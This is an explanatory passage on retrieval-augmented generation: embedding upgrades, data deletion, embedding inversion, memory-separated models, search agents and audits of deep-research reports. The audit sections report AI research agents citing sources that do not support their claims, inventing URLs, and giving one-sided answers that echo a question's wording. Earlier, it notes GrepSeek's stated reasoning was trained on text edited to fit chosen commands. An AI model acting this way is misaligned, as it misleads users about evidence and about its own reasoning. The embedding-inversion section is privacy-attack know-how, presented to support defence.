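When the embedding model changes, the safe remedy is to embed every passage again, which can take days for hundreds of millions of documents. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) instead uses a small learned function to convert the new model's query embeddings into the old model's format, so that the old index can stay in use. Vejendla reported that this recovered 95 to 99% of the search quality of a full re-embedding.

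In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that this compares the adapter with the wrong alternative. An office that does nothing keeps the old model, so the adapter is worth installing only if it beats the old model. They tried five kinds of adapter on 15 upgrades. The table shows the percentage of relevant passages in the top ten results for four of the upgrades, using the best adapter for each.

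| Upgrade | Old model | New model | New queries, adapter, old index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM to bge-base | 83.4 | 88.1 | 56.2 |
| bge-base to Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 88.1 | 90.7 | 78.0 |
| Small to larger CodeSage, for program code | 98.9 | 99.0 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | 86.5 | 90.7 | 86.9 |

The CodeSage adapter recovers almost 99% of the new model's quality, but the old model already reached 99.9% of it. Only the upgrade within the Qwen3 family beat the old model, and by less than the margin that Zhao and colleagues had chosen in advance as meaningful. These results don't contradict Vejendla's figures, which come from other models and data, but they show that an adapter can score well on his measure and still be worse than keeping the old model.

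Another shortcut uses the old index to find, say, 50 candidates for each query. The system embeds those candidates with the new model, ranks them again, and keeps the new embeddings. A passage avoids re-embedding only as long as every query misses it. If P(d) is the chance that a query's candidates include passage d, the expected share of the store that the system has re-embedded after m queries is

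1 − (1/N) · Σ (1 − P(d))^m ≤ 1 − (1 − K/N)^m, with the sum running over the passages d

where N is the number of passages and K the number of candidates. The right-hand side is the case where all passages are equally popular. For a million passages, 50 candidates and 6,980 queries, it gives 29.5%. The measured shares were 25 to 27%, because some passages turn up for many queries. An operator can thus estimate the cost from the old index before embedding anything with the new model.

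During the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, search quality was only 0.2 points below the new model's. But the office can't retire the old index until the system has embedded every passage, so this method spreads the work out without reducing it. A third approach trains the new model to fit the old embeddings. According to *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026), this avoids updating the store but can make the new model worse at telling texts apart.

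A small office doesn't need these shortcuts. On the single graphics card Zhao and colleagues used, processing 50 passages took at most 187 milliseconds, so 2,000 would take less than eight seconds. An office should still compare the old and new models on its own questions before switching, because in one of the tested model changes, from bge-base to e5-base, the new model was very slightly worse.

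### Exchanging one part of a tuned system

Lewis and colleagues trained the query encoder together with the generator, so each adapted to the other. When they froze the retriever and trained only the generator, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 44.0% to 41.2%, and from 43.5% to 37.8% for the variant that can use a different passage for each token. Replacing one of two jointly trained parts risks losing at least this gain. The loss could be larger, because the generator in this comparison was still trained with the retriever it was tested with.

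Developers of most current systems don't train the retriever and generator together, but they still adjust each to the other by hand. *RAG Without the Lag* (2025) observed practitioners repairing RAG systems and found that changing retrieval often required changing generation, and vice versa. For instance, a developer who lengthens the retrieved passages may have to rewrite the prompt.

Improvements measured one part at a time also don't add up reliably. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a system that combined three techniques gained 17.2%, which was 63% less than expected from their separate gains. Across configurations, scores for retrieval quality were almost unrelated to scores for how well the answers were grounded in the passages. An office that picks a new retriever by its search score could therefore get answers that follow the passages less closely.

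A stronger retriever or generator usually helps, but less than one might hope. *One Size Does Not Fit All!* (2026) paired retrievers and generators of different strengths and found that stronger ones mostly gave better answers, with some exceptions. Having the generator reason more brought small and inconsistent gains, particularly with a weak retriever. *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (Leto, Bhati and colleagues, 2024) found that somewhat less accurate search made little difference to the answers. An office may therefore be able to use a slightly worse index, as long as the passage with the rule still reaches the generator.

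Prompts are harder to judge because the evidence comes from other tasks. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned a prompt for each of 11 models and tried it on the other ten, using questions about whether one text follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found gains in 31 of 49 transfers between models and losses in 16. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite helped its own model more than any other prompt did, but it made five of seven other models worse.

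These averages suggest that a prompt usually keeps working when the model changes, but they may not hold for one office's prompt and new model. The office also depends on particular instructions, such as the one to answer only from the passages. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, the instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge worked far better with GPT-5.5 than with DeepSeek V3. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites research that found only weak agreement across models in which prompts work best. The office should therefore repeat its test with altered rules whenever it changes the generator, even if the documents stay the same.

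### Following a deletion

Suppose the office withdraws its 2024 guide. The guide contains the old 30-day rule and also a sample letter with the name and address of a former tenant, who has asked the office to erase them. The information can survive in several places:

1. An employee deletes the PDF, but copies remain in backups and on the old website. If a program imports that website every night, the guide will be back in the store the next morning.
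2. The indexing program deletes the guide's passages. It can find them only if each one carries the identifier of the document it came from.
3. The program deletes the embeddings. Some vector databases at first only mark an entry as deleted and leave the numbers on the disk until a later clean-up.
4. The system may have saved answers to common questions to avoid generating them again. A saved "30 days [1]" can outlive the guide, with a link that no longer opens.
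5. A language model may have used the guide to write a summary of the office's rules or a list of frequent questions. Deleting every passage with the guide's identifier won't remove this text, unless the office recorded which sources it came from.
6. The generator may have learned the rule or the address in training, because the guide was on a public website for two years. No deletion in the store reaches this copy.

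The tenant's request calls for more care than the old rule. The assistant will still answer correctly if the 30-day rule survives in a backup it doesn't search, but an address in that backup is personal data that someone could find.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An office that deletes a text but keeps its embedding may still expose the text, because an attack called embedding inversion can reconstruct a text from its embedding. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) reports that early work by Song and Raghunathan in 2020 recovered 50 to 70% of a sentence's words, and it extends the attack to indexes of page images.

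*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) describes a stronger method, vec2text. The attacker collects ordinary texts, embeds them with the same model that produced the target embeddings, and trains a network to predict each text from its embedding. A second network then repeatedly corrects the guess. According to the paper, embeddings need the same precautions as the original text. This also matters for offices that keep the text on their own systems and send only embeddings to an outside company's database.

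Vec2text needs a new inversion network for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) introduces ZSinvert. Once ZSinvert's correction network is trained, the method works with any embedding model. Its reconstructions are less exact than vec2text's but close in meaning. On emails from the energy company Enron, it recovered sensitive information at a rate above 80% for every embedding model tested. A reconstruction that got the wording of the former tenant's letter wrong could still reveal the tenant's name and address.

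*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) points out that organisations that keep only embeddings to comply with data minimisation rules may still be storing recoverable text. The housing office should delete the embeddings along with the passages, including in backups.

### Hiding a fact that the model has learned

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a trained model. The strictest form, exact unlearning, requires the result to be indistinguishable from a model trained without the data. According to *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2024), exact unlearning is practical only for tiny models. The paper instead explores changing the external knowledge base so that the retrieved text alters the model's answers. For example, the office could add an entry that marks the tenant's address as confidential.

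Such an entry hides the address without removing it. The entry fails if the retriever does not return it, if the generator does not follow it, or if someone uses the same model without the office's store. *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (2025) distinguishes unlearning from de-indexing, in which a search engine stops listing a page that still exists. Hiding a fact through retrieval is closer to de-indexing. The same paper notes that models tend to retain knowledge even after attempts to make them unlearn it.

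### Early models with a large external memory

A more thorough solution is to keep the information out of the weights from the start. Two older designs, kNN-LM and RETRO, gave language models a large external memory but didn't separate what was stored there from what was stored in the weights.

Khandelwal and co-authors introduced kNN-LM in 2020. Its store has an entry for every token of a text collection. Each entry pairs the token with a vector for the words before it. To predict the next token after a text x, the system finds the stored vectors closest to the vector for x and gives more weight to the tokens that followed them:

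P_kNN(y|x) ∝ Σ exp(−distance), with the sum over the retrieved entries whose token is y

P(y|x) = λ · P_LM(y|x) + (1 − λ) · P_kNN(y|x)

Here P_LM is the prediction from the weights, and the developers choose λ between 0 and 1. Suppose the text so far is "The landlord must give", the weights give "60" a probability of 0.2, the store gives it 0.9, and λ is 0.5. The combined probability is then 0.55. An operator can list the entries behind the 0.9 and delete those that came from a particular document, but can't do the same for the 0.2.

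RETRO (Borgeaud et al., 2022) retrieves pieces of text and feeds them into the model's internal layers through cross-attention. Unlike kNN-LM, it has no separate term for the store's contribution, because the store influences the whole computation.

Earlier systems of this kind trained the weights on the same text they put in the store. As in ordinary RAG, deleting an entry from the store therefore does not remove what training stored in the weights.

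### SILO: risky text only in the store

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on text with little legal risk and put copyrighted or private text only in the store. They trained their main model on public-domain text and permissively licensed software, mostly program code and legal documents. They compared it with Pythia, a model of similar size whose training data included books, news and emails.

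The table compares the perplexity of SILO without a store, with a retrieved passage in the prompt, and with the kNN-LM method. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

| Text | No store | Passage in the prompt | kNN-LM | Pythia, no store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
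| Enron emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight kinds | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

With kNN-LM, the store closed about 90% of the average gap to Pythia, but results varied widely by kind of text. The store closed only 28% of the gap on books, while SILO did better than Pythia on news and emails. The comparison also favours SILO because Pythia had no store, and Min and colleagues found that adding one improves Pythia too. Each kind of text had its own store of up to a billion entries, and in practice the system would have to choose the right one. Putting a passage in the prompt, as ordinary RAG does, closed only 27% of the gap.

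Min and colleagues guarantee that text removed from the store no longer contributes to any prediction. This guarantee is much stronger than ordinary RAG's, provided the risky text was absent from the training data. They acknowledge that licences vary by country and that they didn't filter personal information out of the training text. If a public court record in the training data contained the tenant's address, deleting the office's letter from the store wouldn't remove the address from the training data.

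### Models trained to look facts up

SILO separates whole documents, while in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the facts from the rest of each sentence. Later papers call such systems limited-memory language models, also abbreviated LMLM.

A language model first marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and stored them as 54.6 million entries of the form (entity, relation) → value, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → 15 August 1769. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues inserted a lookup into the text before each value and trained new models with this loss:

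loss = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1}), with the sum running over all tokens except the looked-up values

Training does not reward the model for predicting "15 August 1769", so it does little to make the model memorise the date. The model learns to write the lookup instead. When the trained model writes a lookup, a program finds the closest entry in the database and inserts its value.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written lookup with a vector from the model's hidden state. Its store contains pieces of original text, each linked to its source document. The largest version has 2.2 billion entries, but the results below come from one with about 240 million, all from Wikipedia. The table compares the largest model from each study with an ordinary model trained on the same text. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports.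 In T-REx, the model completes factual statements.

| Model | Parameters | FactScore | T-REx (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 2025 study | 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| LMLM, database off | 382 million | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Ordinary model, 2026 study | 360 million | 11.9 | 50.5 |
| Co-LMLM | 360 million | 33.3 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM, store off | 360 million | 16.2 | 33.3 |

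LMLM's FactScore is close to that of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored 34.0. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Co-LMLM scored 21.7% with its store and 0.5% without it. Feldman and colleagues note that 21.7% is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's published score, but SimpleQA tests what models remember, and Co-LMLM used a store of about 240 million entries.

Neither study found a loss in general language understanding compared with ordinary models of the same size. However, marking the facts takes a lot of computation, and each lookup lengthens the text. With a GPT-2 model of 355 million parameters, ordinary RAG scored 75.8% on T-REx, compared with 58.7% for LMLM, though LMLM had the higher FactScore.

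The models without their stores still completed 33 to 39% of the T-REx statements. Some of these are easy to guess, such as one where the answer is "actor", the profession of an Indian born in 1968. But the result is also consistent with some factual knowledge remaining in the weights, as Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues acknowledge.

Co-LMLM is more accurate than LMLM but harder to inspect in one respect. An LMLM lookup is readable text, so a person can read both the query and the result, but with Co-LMLM they can read only the result. This matters because most of Co-LMLM's errors on one set of questions about obscure subjects came from retrieving the wrong entry.

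### How complete the deletions are

Both studies tested deletion with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions each. In the LMLM test, the developers deleted the entries for 5% of the data and compared the result with a model that had never seen that data. A statistical test found no significant difference, though this doesn't prove that there is none. The deletion took only a database operation and didn't reduce the model's other abilities, whereas NPO, a leading method that changes the weights, did reduce them.

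In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested the deletion of individual facts. They asked the released LMLM the same question with the full database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and retrieval switched off. Across 12,228 deletions, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases with retrieval off.

This figure may be too favourable. When retrieval was off, the lookup returned "unknown", and the model may have repeated that instead of answering from its weights. Even with the full database, the model gave the exact answer only about 33 to 46% of the time, so it was often wrong for other reasons.

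With retrieval on, the deleted answer came back more often. The rate was 0.7% for the released database, 3.7% for small databases with one entry per fact, and 13.6% for databases in which other entries pointed to the same answer. In one example, Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, but the model still answered "Washington, D.C." because another entry gave it as the seat of the US government. The program was set to return the closest remaining entry even when it matched poorly, which made such recoveries more likely.

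The housing office has the same problem whichever model it uses. It may delete every passage with the words "30 days" and still keep a sample timetable in which a tenant who leaves on 1 May gets notice on 1 April. Raeesi and Roed suggest catching such passages by also deleting entries whose embeddings are close to the deleted entry's. But the embedding of the current guide's 60-day rule would also be close, so a person would have to review the matches.

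These models have at most a few hundred million parameters, and nobody has shown that the separation holds at the size of current commercial models. The LMLM database's format also limits its usefulness to an office. An entry such as (tenancy, notice period) → 60 days is easy to correct and delete, but it cannot include the condition that the tenancy must have lasted more than a year.

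## When a model runs its own searches

A search agent is a language model that decides, in a loop, what to search for, what to read and when to stop. Suppose a tenant of eight months asks the housing office's assistant how much notice she must get. The fixed pipeline searches once, finds the 60-day rule and answers, even if the next passage limits the rule to tenancies of more than a year. A search agent can keep looking after it finds the rule.

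### The loop

In each turn, the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool and reads what the tool returns. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, write a run as a sequence:

H = (τ₁, a₁, o₁, τ₂, a₂, o₂, …, τ_T, a_T)

Here τ is the reasoning, a is the action and o is the result. The last action is the answer, which ends the run. Before each turn, the model reads the whole sequence so far. Many agents follow this pattern, which Shunyu Yao and co-authors introduced in 2023 under the name ReAct.

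For the tenant's question, a run might go like this:

1. The model writes that it needs the notice rule and searches for "landlord notice tenant". The tool returns the 60-day rule.
2. The model writes that there may be exceptions and opens the guide at that point. The tool returns the surrounding lines, including the condition about tenancies of more than a year.
3. The model writes that eight months is too short and searches for "notice tenancy under one year". The tool returns a passage on short tenancies.
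4. The model answers and cites the passages.

The fixed pipeline uses the tenant's question as its only query, while an agent writes its own queries and can change the next one based on each result. The agent can recover from a bad first search, but a misleading result can also send all later searches in the wrong direction.

### From interleaved search to commercial products

IRCoT (Harsh Trivedi and co-authors, 2023), an early system, alternated between reasoning and retrieval. Search-O1 (2025) also had a model search while it reasoned, without training it for the task. Search-R1 (2025) added reinforcement learning. Its model practises on questions with known answers, and a program rewards correct answers.

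Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *GrepSeek*, explain the training method they used for their own agent and for their version of Search-R1. For each question, the model makes several attempts, five in their case. Each attempt i receives a reward R_i for how closely its answer matches the correct one, and the program then computes

A_i = (R_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ is the mean reward of the group, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of five attempts are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the right ones get about +1.2 and the wrong ones about −0.8. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more likely, including their search queries. The GrepSeek reward depends only on the final answer and its format. An attempt that searched badly and then guessed correctly from memory earns as much as one that found and read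 the right page.

Salemi and colleagues compared these methods on eight sets of questions, using the same 9-billion-parameter model throughout. The table gives each method's average score with its best retriever, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.246 |
| One fixed retrieval | 0.392 |
| IRCoT | 0.317 |
| Search-O1 | 0.437 |
| Search-R1 | 0.495 |
| GrepSeek | 0.523 |

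IRCoT did worse than a single retrieval, so searching repeatedly doesn't help by itself. The trained agents did best.

Deep-research systems apply the same loop to long reports. According to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), the academic system STORM generates varied queries, collects sources, arranges them in an outline and writes a report with citations. OpenAI describes its Deep Research product as combining hundreds of online sources into a report like one an analyst would write. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that every major provider offered a deep-research mode by April 2026.

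The products have advanced further than the evidence about how much people can trust their reports. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, notes that some benchmarks now score a report's quality separately from the accuracy of its citations. But it found no benchmark that traces a claim through its citation to the passage in the source and also assesses that source's reliability.

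### PI-SERINI: BM25 inside a loop

Hsu and colleagues built a search agent, PI-SERINI, to find out whether a capable model still needs a neural retriever. They tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions and a fixed store of 100,195 documents averaging more than 5,000 words. The questions combine obscure clues. The answer to one, for example, is the school mentioned in a November 2019 interview with an artist who grew up in a town of about 114,000 people.

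The agent has three tools. The "search" tool runs BM25, saves a ranking of up to 1,000 documents, and displays excerpts from the top five. The model can use "read_search_results" to look further down a saved ranking and "read_document" to read a document in blocks of up to 200 lines by default. After 210 seconds, the program blocks the tools and prompts the model to answer, and after 300 seconds it ends the run.

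| Agent | Model | Retriever | Correct (%) | Searches per question | Cost of all 830 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier released agent | GPT-5 | BM25 | 58.3 | 23.2 | $400 |
| Earlier released agent | GPT-5 | embeddings | 73.0 | 21.7 | $361 |
| PI-SERINI | GPT-5 | BM25 | 74.6 | 11.1 | $95 |
| PI-SERINI | Claude Opus 4.7 | BM25 | 69.8 | 6.8 | $247 |
| PI-SERINI | GPT-5.5 | BM25 | 83.1 | 13.5 | $292 |

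With GPT-5, PI-SERINI did slightly better than the released agent that used embeddings. But the released agent had only one tool, which returned five results per search, so this doesn't show that BM25 is as good as dense retrieval. Testing that would require running PI-SERINI with a dense retriever, which Hsu and colleagues didn't do.

Hsu and colleagues also raised BM25's settings from the software's defaults of 0.9 for k₁ and 0.4 for b to 25 and 1. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word then count 7.4 times as much as one, compared with 1.7 times under the defaults. This suits long documents, where a passing mention means little, but it would not suit an office with short passages. On 100 of the questions, the change raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82%. But the researchers chose the settings by trying them on 100 of the benchmark's own questions, which probably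 inflates the results a little.

### Surfaced, previewed, opened and cited

PI-SERINI records four sets of documents for each question:

- **Surfaced:** the search returned the document somewhere in its ranking of up to 1,000.
- **Previewed:** the model saw an excerpt.
- **Opened:** the model read at least part of the document.
- **Cited:** the final answer refers to it.

An ordinary RAG system puts every passage it retrieves into the prompt, so the surfaced and previewed sets are the same. In an agent, they can differ widely. With GPT-5.5, the surfaced set contained on average 94.7% of the documents needed to answer a question, while the previewed set contained 73.6%. The model opened or cited only 58.9%. BM25 therefore found about a fifth of the needed documents without the model previewing them. Returning more results per search hardly increases the previewed share. With GPT-5.4, going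 from 5 to 1,000 results raised the surfaced share from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the previewed share never exceeded 74.7%.

The difference between surfaced and previewed evidence also matters when comparing agents. Hsu and colleagues compare PI-SERINI's surfaced share with 79.0% for the released GPT-5 agent that used embeddings. That agent received every result it surfaced, so PI-SERINI's previewed share, 62.7% with the same model, is the fairer comparison. PI-SERINI received less of the evidence but answered slightly more questions correctly. It may have used that evidence better, or needed only part of the evidence to identify the answer.

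Suppose the housing office's current guide ranks 40th in a search and the 2024 guide ranks second. A log that lists only "retrieved documents" would include both, and someone checking a wrong answer might conclude that the model ignored the current guide. The four sets would show that the model never saw it, so the office should improve the ranking instead of the prompt. The opened set doesn't show which documents the model used, since a model can open a document and still answer from its training.

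### Plain text search and vector search

Some agents search without ranking the results. They use grep, a command that prints every line in a file that matches a given pattern. A search for "notice" returns each line with that word, in the order the lines appear in the file.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories. It tested ten combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the loop and passes results to the model. When the results went straight into the model's context, grep scored higher in all ten, by between 1.7 and 23.3 percentage points. When the harness saved the results to a file that the model had to open, vector search scored higher in five. The delivery method can matter more than the search method. With grep, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scored 93.1% when it received the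 results directly and 55.2% when it had to open a file.

Grep's ten wins are weaker evidence than they seem. A second experiment in the paper repeats the same setting for nine of the combinations, and vector search is ahead in five of them. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scores 76.7% with grep in one table and 94.0% in the other, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The harness used in half of the combinations started each run by giving the model 15 vector search results, apparently even in the grep runs. The questions also suit grep, because many ask for an exact date, number or preference that someone typed into the chat.

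GrepSeek extends the idea to 21 million Wikipedia passages. Its small model learned to chain commands, for example by finding all passages with one name and keeping only those that also contain another. It scored highest on five of the eight question sets, and its advantage was largest on questions that require finding several facts in sequence. Scanning 14 gigabytes of text took 5.4 seconds per search. Salemi and colleagues cut this to 0.07 seconds, without changing the results, by using a word list to skip passages that can't match.

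A third system, READ, works inside one long document. *Beyond Top-K* tested it on the 780-page accounts of an Indian state, where a number means little without its heading. The heading that gives the unit is typically 13 lines above the number, and the two main units differ by a factor of 100. Cutting the text into passages can separate a number from its heading, just as it separated the notice rule from its condition. READ can search for a line, see where it is and read upwards to the heading.

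READ answered 58.8% of 51 questions correctly. Dense retrieval answered 15.7%, or 35.3% with better settings. An agent that could repeat vector searches answered 27.5%, so repeating searches didn't solve the problem by itself. But a single BM25 search reached 51.0% at about a third of READ's cost per question, and the study is too small to show which of the two is more accurate. The researchers also added questions after an earlier version with 25 had shown no significant differences, and they acknowledge that the new questions were in areas where passage-based search is weak. The results are decent evidence against using embeddings for documents full of similar numbers, but little evidence that agents are better than BM25.

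Text search fails in some predictable ways:

- **Different words.** Grep has the same trouble as BM25 with "tenant" and "renter". An agent can try again with other words, but only if it thinks of the right one.
- **Different spellings.** GrepSeek missed names with accents, and its score on PopQA was significantly lower than that of the best version of Search-R1.
- **Different number formats.** A literal search for 48964.89 misses "48,964.89". READ removes the commas before matching, though in its small test a version without this step did no worse.
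- **No ranking.** If a common word matches hundreds of lines, the best one may come last. GrepSeek usually keeps only the first few matches, so it can cut off the line it needs.

For a housing office, plain text search over a few hundred pages would be fast and cheap.

### What a reader can learn from the steps

A grep command is easier to check than an embedding score because anyone with the same files can see which lines match and why. READ's steps also show which lines the model read, which can reveal where an error began. In one case, a system seemed to have failed on a question about interest rates, but its record showed that it had found the right lines. The PDF converter had put the digits in one table cell and the decimal point in the cell below, so 11.00 per cent became 1100.

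The same kind of record helps when several models share the work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines systems in which an "orchestrator" model combines the notes of "researcher" models. One researcher model wrote that an investment by the accounting firm PwC came to about 0.5% of its annual fee income, but the source it cited doesn't contain this figure. It came from other documents the model had received but not cited. Without the intermediate notes, the figure would have looked made up.

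But readable steps don't guarantee that an answer uses only what is in the text. *Beyond Top-K* checked whether every number in an answer appeared in the text the system retrieved or read. This was true of 58.0% of READ's answers and 67.3% of BM25's. The check is crude, since a correctly calculated total fails if it isn't printed in the document, but READ showed no advantage on it.

The larger difficulty is that the model now makes choices developers used to make, some of them from memory. Hsu and colleagues published the models' queries for the question about the artist's school. GPT-5.5 guessed that the artist came from Warrington, which the question doesn't mention, and found nothing useful. It then returned to the clues about the town's population and the history of its name, arrived at Crawley and found the singer Dani Sylvia. Claude Opus 4.7 saw the name Renato Paris in an early result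 and kept pursuing it. It searched for an Italian town, several music schools and a musician associated with him, none of which the question mentions. Hsu and colleagues call this premature branch commitment.

In that example, a reader can spot the guesses because the names appear in the queries. Memory can also influence a search less visibly. Suppose a model learned the 30-day rule in training and searches for "30 days notice landlord". It finds the 2024 guide, reads the rule there and cites it. The guide supports the answer and may have influenced it, so the citation could count as faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition. But the model found that guide because it searched for the rule it remembered, and a search for "notice period" might have found the current guide. Testing whether the cited page influenced the answer would not reveal this.

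PI-SERINI's prompt requires the model to give a reason of at most 100 words for every tool call. These reasons make a run much easier to follow, but they can mislead. Before one search, GPT-5.5 wrote that it was using "the town clue Warrington", although Hsu and colleagues count Warrington as an unverified guess. Someone who read only the reasons would think the question had named the town.

GrepSeek's training gives a more specific reason to doubt the agent's stated reasoning. To create 10,000 example runs, Salemi and colleagues had one language model play two roles. As the Tutor, it worked backwards from the correct answer to find commands that lead to it. As the Planner, it wrote reasoning for each step without seeing the answer. The Tutor then edited this reasoning to justify the command already chosen. The agent trained on these examples before reinforcement learning, so it learned to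 give reasons from text that had been edited to fit a command. Its stated reasons may still be accurate.

*How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), a small study of two agents, similarly notes that its records show what the agents did but not why, and that an agent's stated criteria may leave out something that affected its judgement. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a log of actions isn't enough for auditing, and that each important claim needs to be linked to the evidence for and against it.

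Length is a simpler obstacle to checking. PI-SERINI with GPT-5.5 made about 19 tool calls per question, which a person could review in perhaps half an hour. In the data Rao and colleagues used, Google's deep-research product gave 113 web addresses per report. At two minutes each, checking them would take almost four hours, not counting the pages the system opened but didn't cite, and few people who ask for a report to save time will do that.

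### Audits of deep-research reports

Researchers have therefore audited finished reports in bulk. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to several products in August 2025. Of the questions, 168 were debate questions with leading wording, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. An answer to a debate question counted as one-sided unless it included statements for both sides. A statement counted as unsupported if none of the sources listed in the report supported it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement.

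| Product | One-sided answers (%) | Unsupported statements (%) | Citation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1 | 97.5 | 58.0 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1 | 53.6 | 50.3 |

Some of these numbers are doubtful. The average Perplexity report had about 30 statements, and the study classed about seven of them as relevant to the question. If 97.5% of those seven lacked support, almost none had a good source. But the average report also had about six citations, 58% of them accurate, so nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements classed as irrelevant, which seems unlikely. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%. A language model judged whether sources supported statements, and its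 verdicts correlated only moderately with those of human raters, at 0.62. The ranking of products is therefore uncertain, and all of the products have probably changed since.

The finding that answers are one-sided is easier to believe because the measure is simple. GPT-5's deep-research mode also gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, each time agreeing with the way the question was worded. People who ask why something is true may therefore get a well-cited case for it, whichever side they start from.

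*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models, giving each the same web search tools and 130 research questions. A program then opened every cited page. For the 11 leading commercial models, 94 to 100% of the links worked, and 81 to 96% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39 to 77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best at 76.8%, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 reached 54.2% and GPT-5.4 reached 47.7%. Developers have since released newer models, and these results may not apply to them.

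The method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. When a citation followed several uncited sentences, the program applied it to all of them, although the model may have meant it only for the last. The judge, again a language model, counted uncertain cases as failures.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. The table shows the percentage of cited claims that the source supported.

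| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The shares of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it against others. For example, a model that runs more searches may attempt more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Either way, a longer search doesn't indicate a more reliable report.

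Some references don't exist. Rao and colleagues checked whether cited addresses worked and, if not, whether the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had ever saved a copy. They counted an address with neither as invented. By this measure, 10.7% of the addresses from two 2025 deep-research products were invented, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. Of the two products, Gemini's had a rate of 13.3% and OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%. OpenAI's product had many dead links too, but most had once led to real pages. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but they also admit that the archive misses some real pages, which would make the figures too high.

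*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found both kinds of error in financial reports, where 10 to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. One report dated the end of a British competition inquiry into Amazon to February 2024, but the government page it cited gave 3 November. Another cited a page that had apparently never existed for the price of a company takeover. The price was correct, so a reader who already knew it would have had no reason to check the citation.

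Invented URLs are the easiest of these problems to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell from between 5 and 16% to below 1%. An operator with a record like PI-SERINI's could also reject any citation to a document the agent never opened. Neither check detects a citation to a real page that doesn't support the claim.

One-sided sourcing is harder to detect, because the missing pages don't appear in the report. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) sorted the text that agents retrieved into groups with similar content. All the agents tended to use the larger groups and ignore the smaller ones. The groups Gemini used averaged 4.0 pieces of text, and the ones it ignored averaged 2.5. Agents seem to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so they would favour an old notice period that hundreds of websites still repeat.

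*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) proposes a correction for this selection. Suppose ten pages discuss whether a rent rule works, five on each side, and an agent opens each favourable page with a probability of 0.8 and each critical page with a probability of 0.2. On average it reads four favourable pages and one critical page, and its report could cite all five accurately. To estimate what the whole set supports, an auditor divides the number of pages read on each side by the probability of opening a page on that side. This gives 4/0.8 = 5 favourable pages and 1/0.2 = 5 critical pages, an even split. The auditor needs a list of the candidate pages and the probabilities, and users of a commercial product see neither. If the agent would never open a certain page, that page's probability is zero and the division fails, so the auditor can only give a range of possible conclusions.

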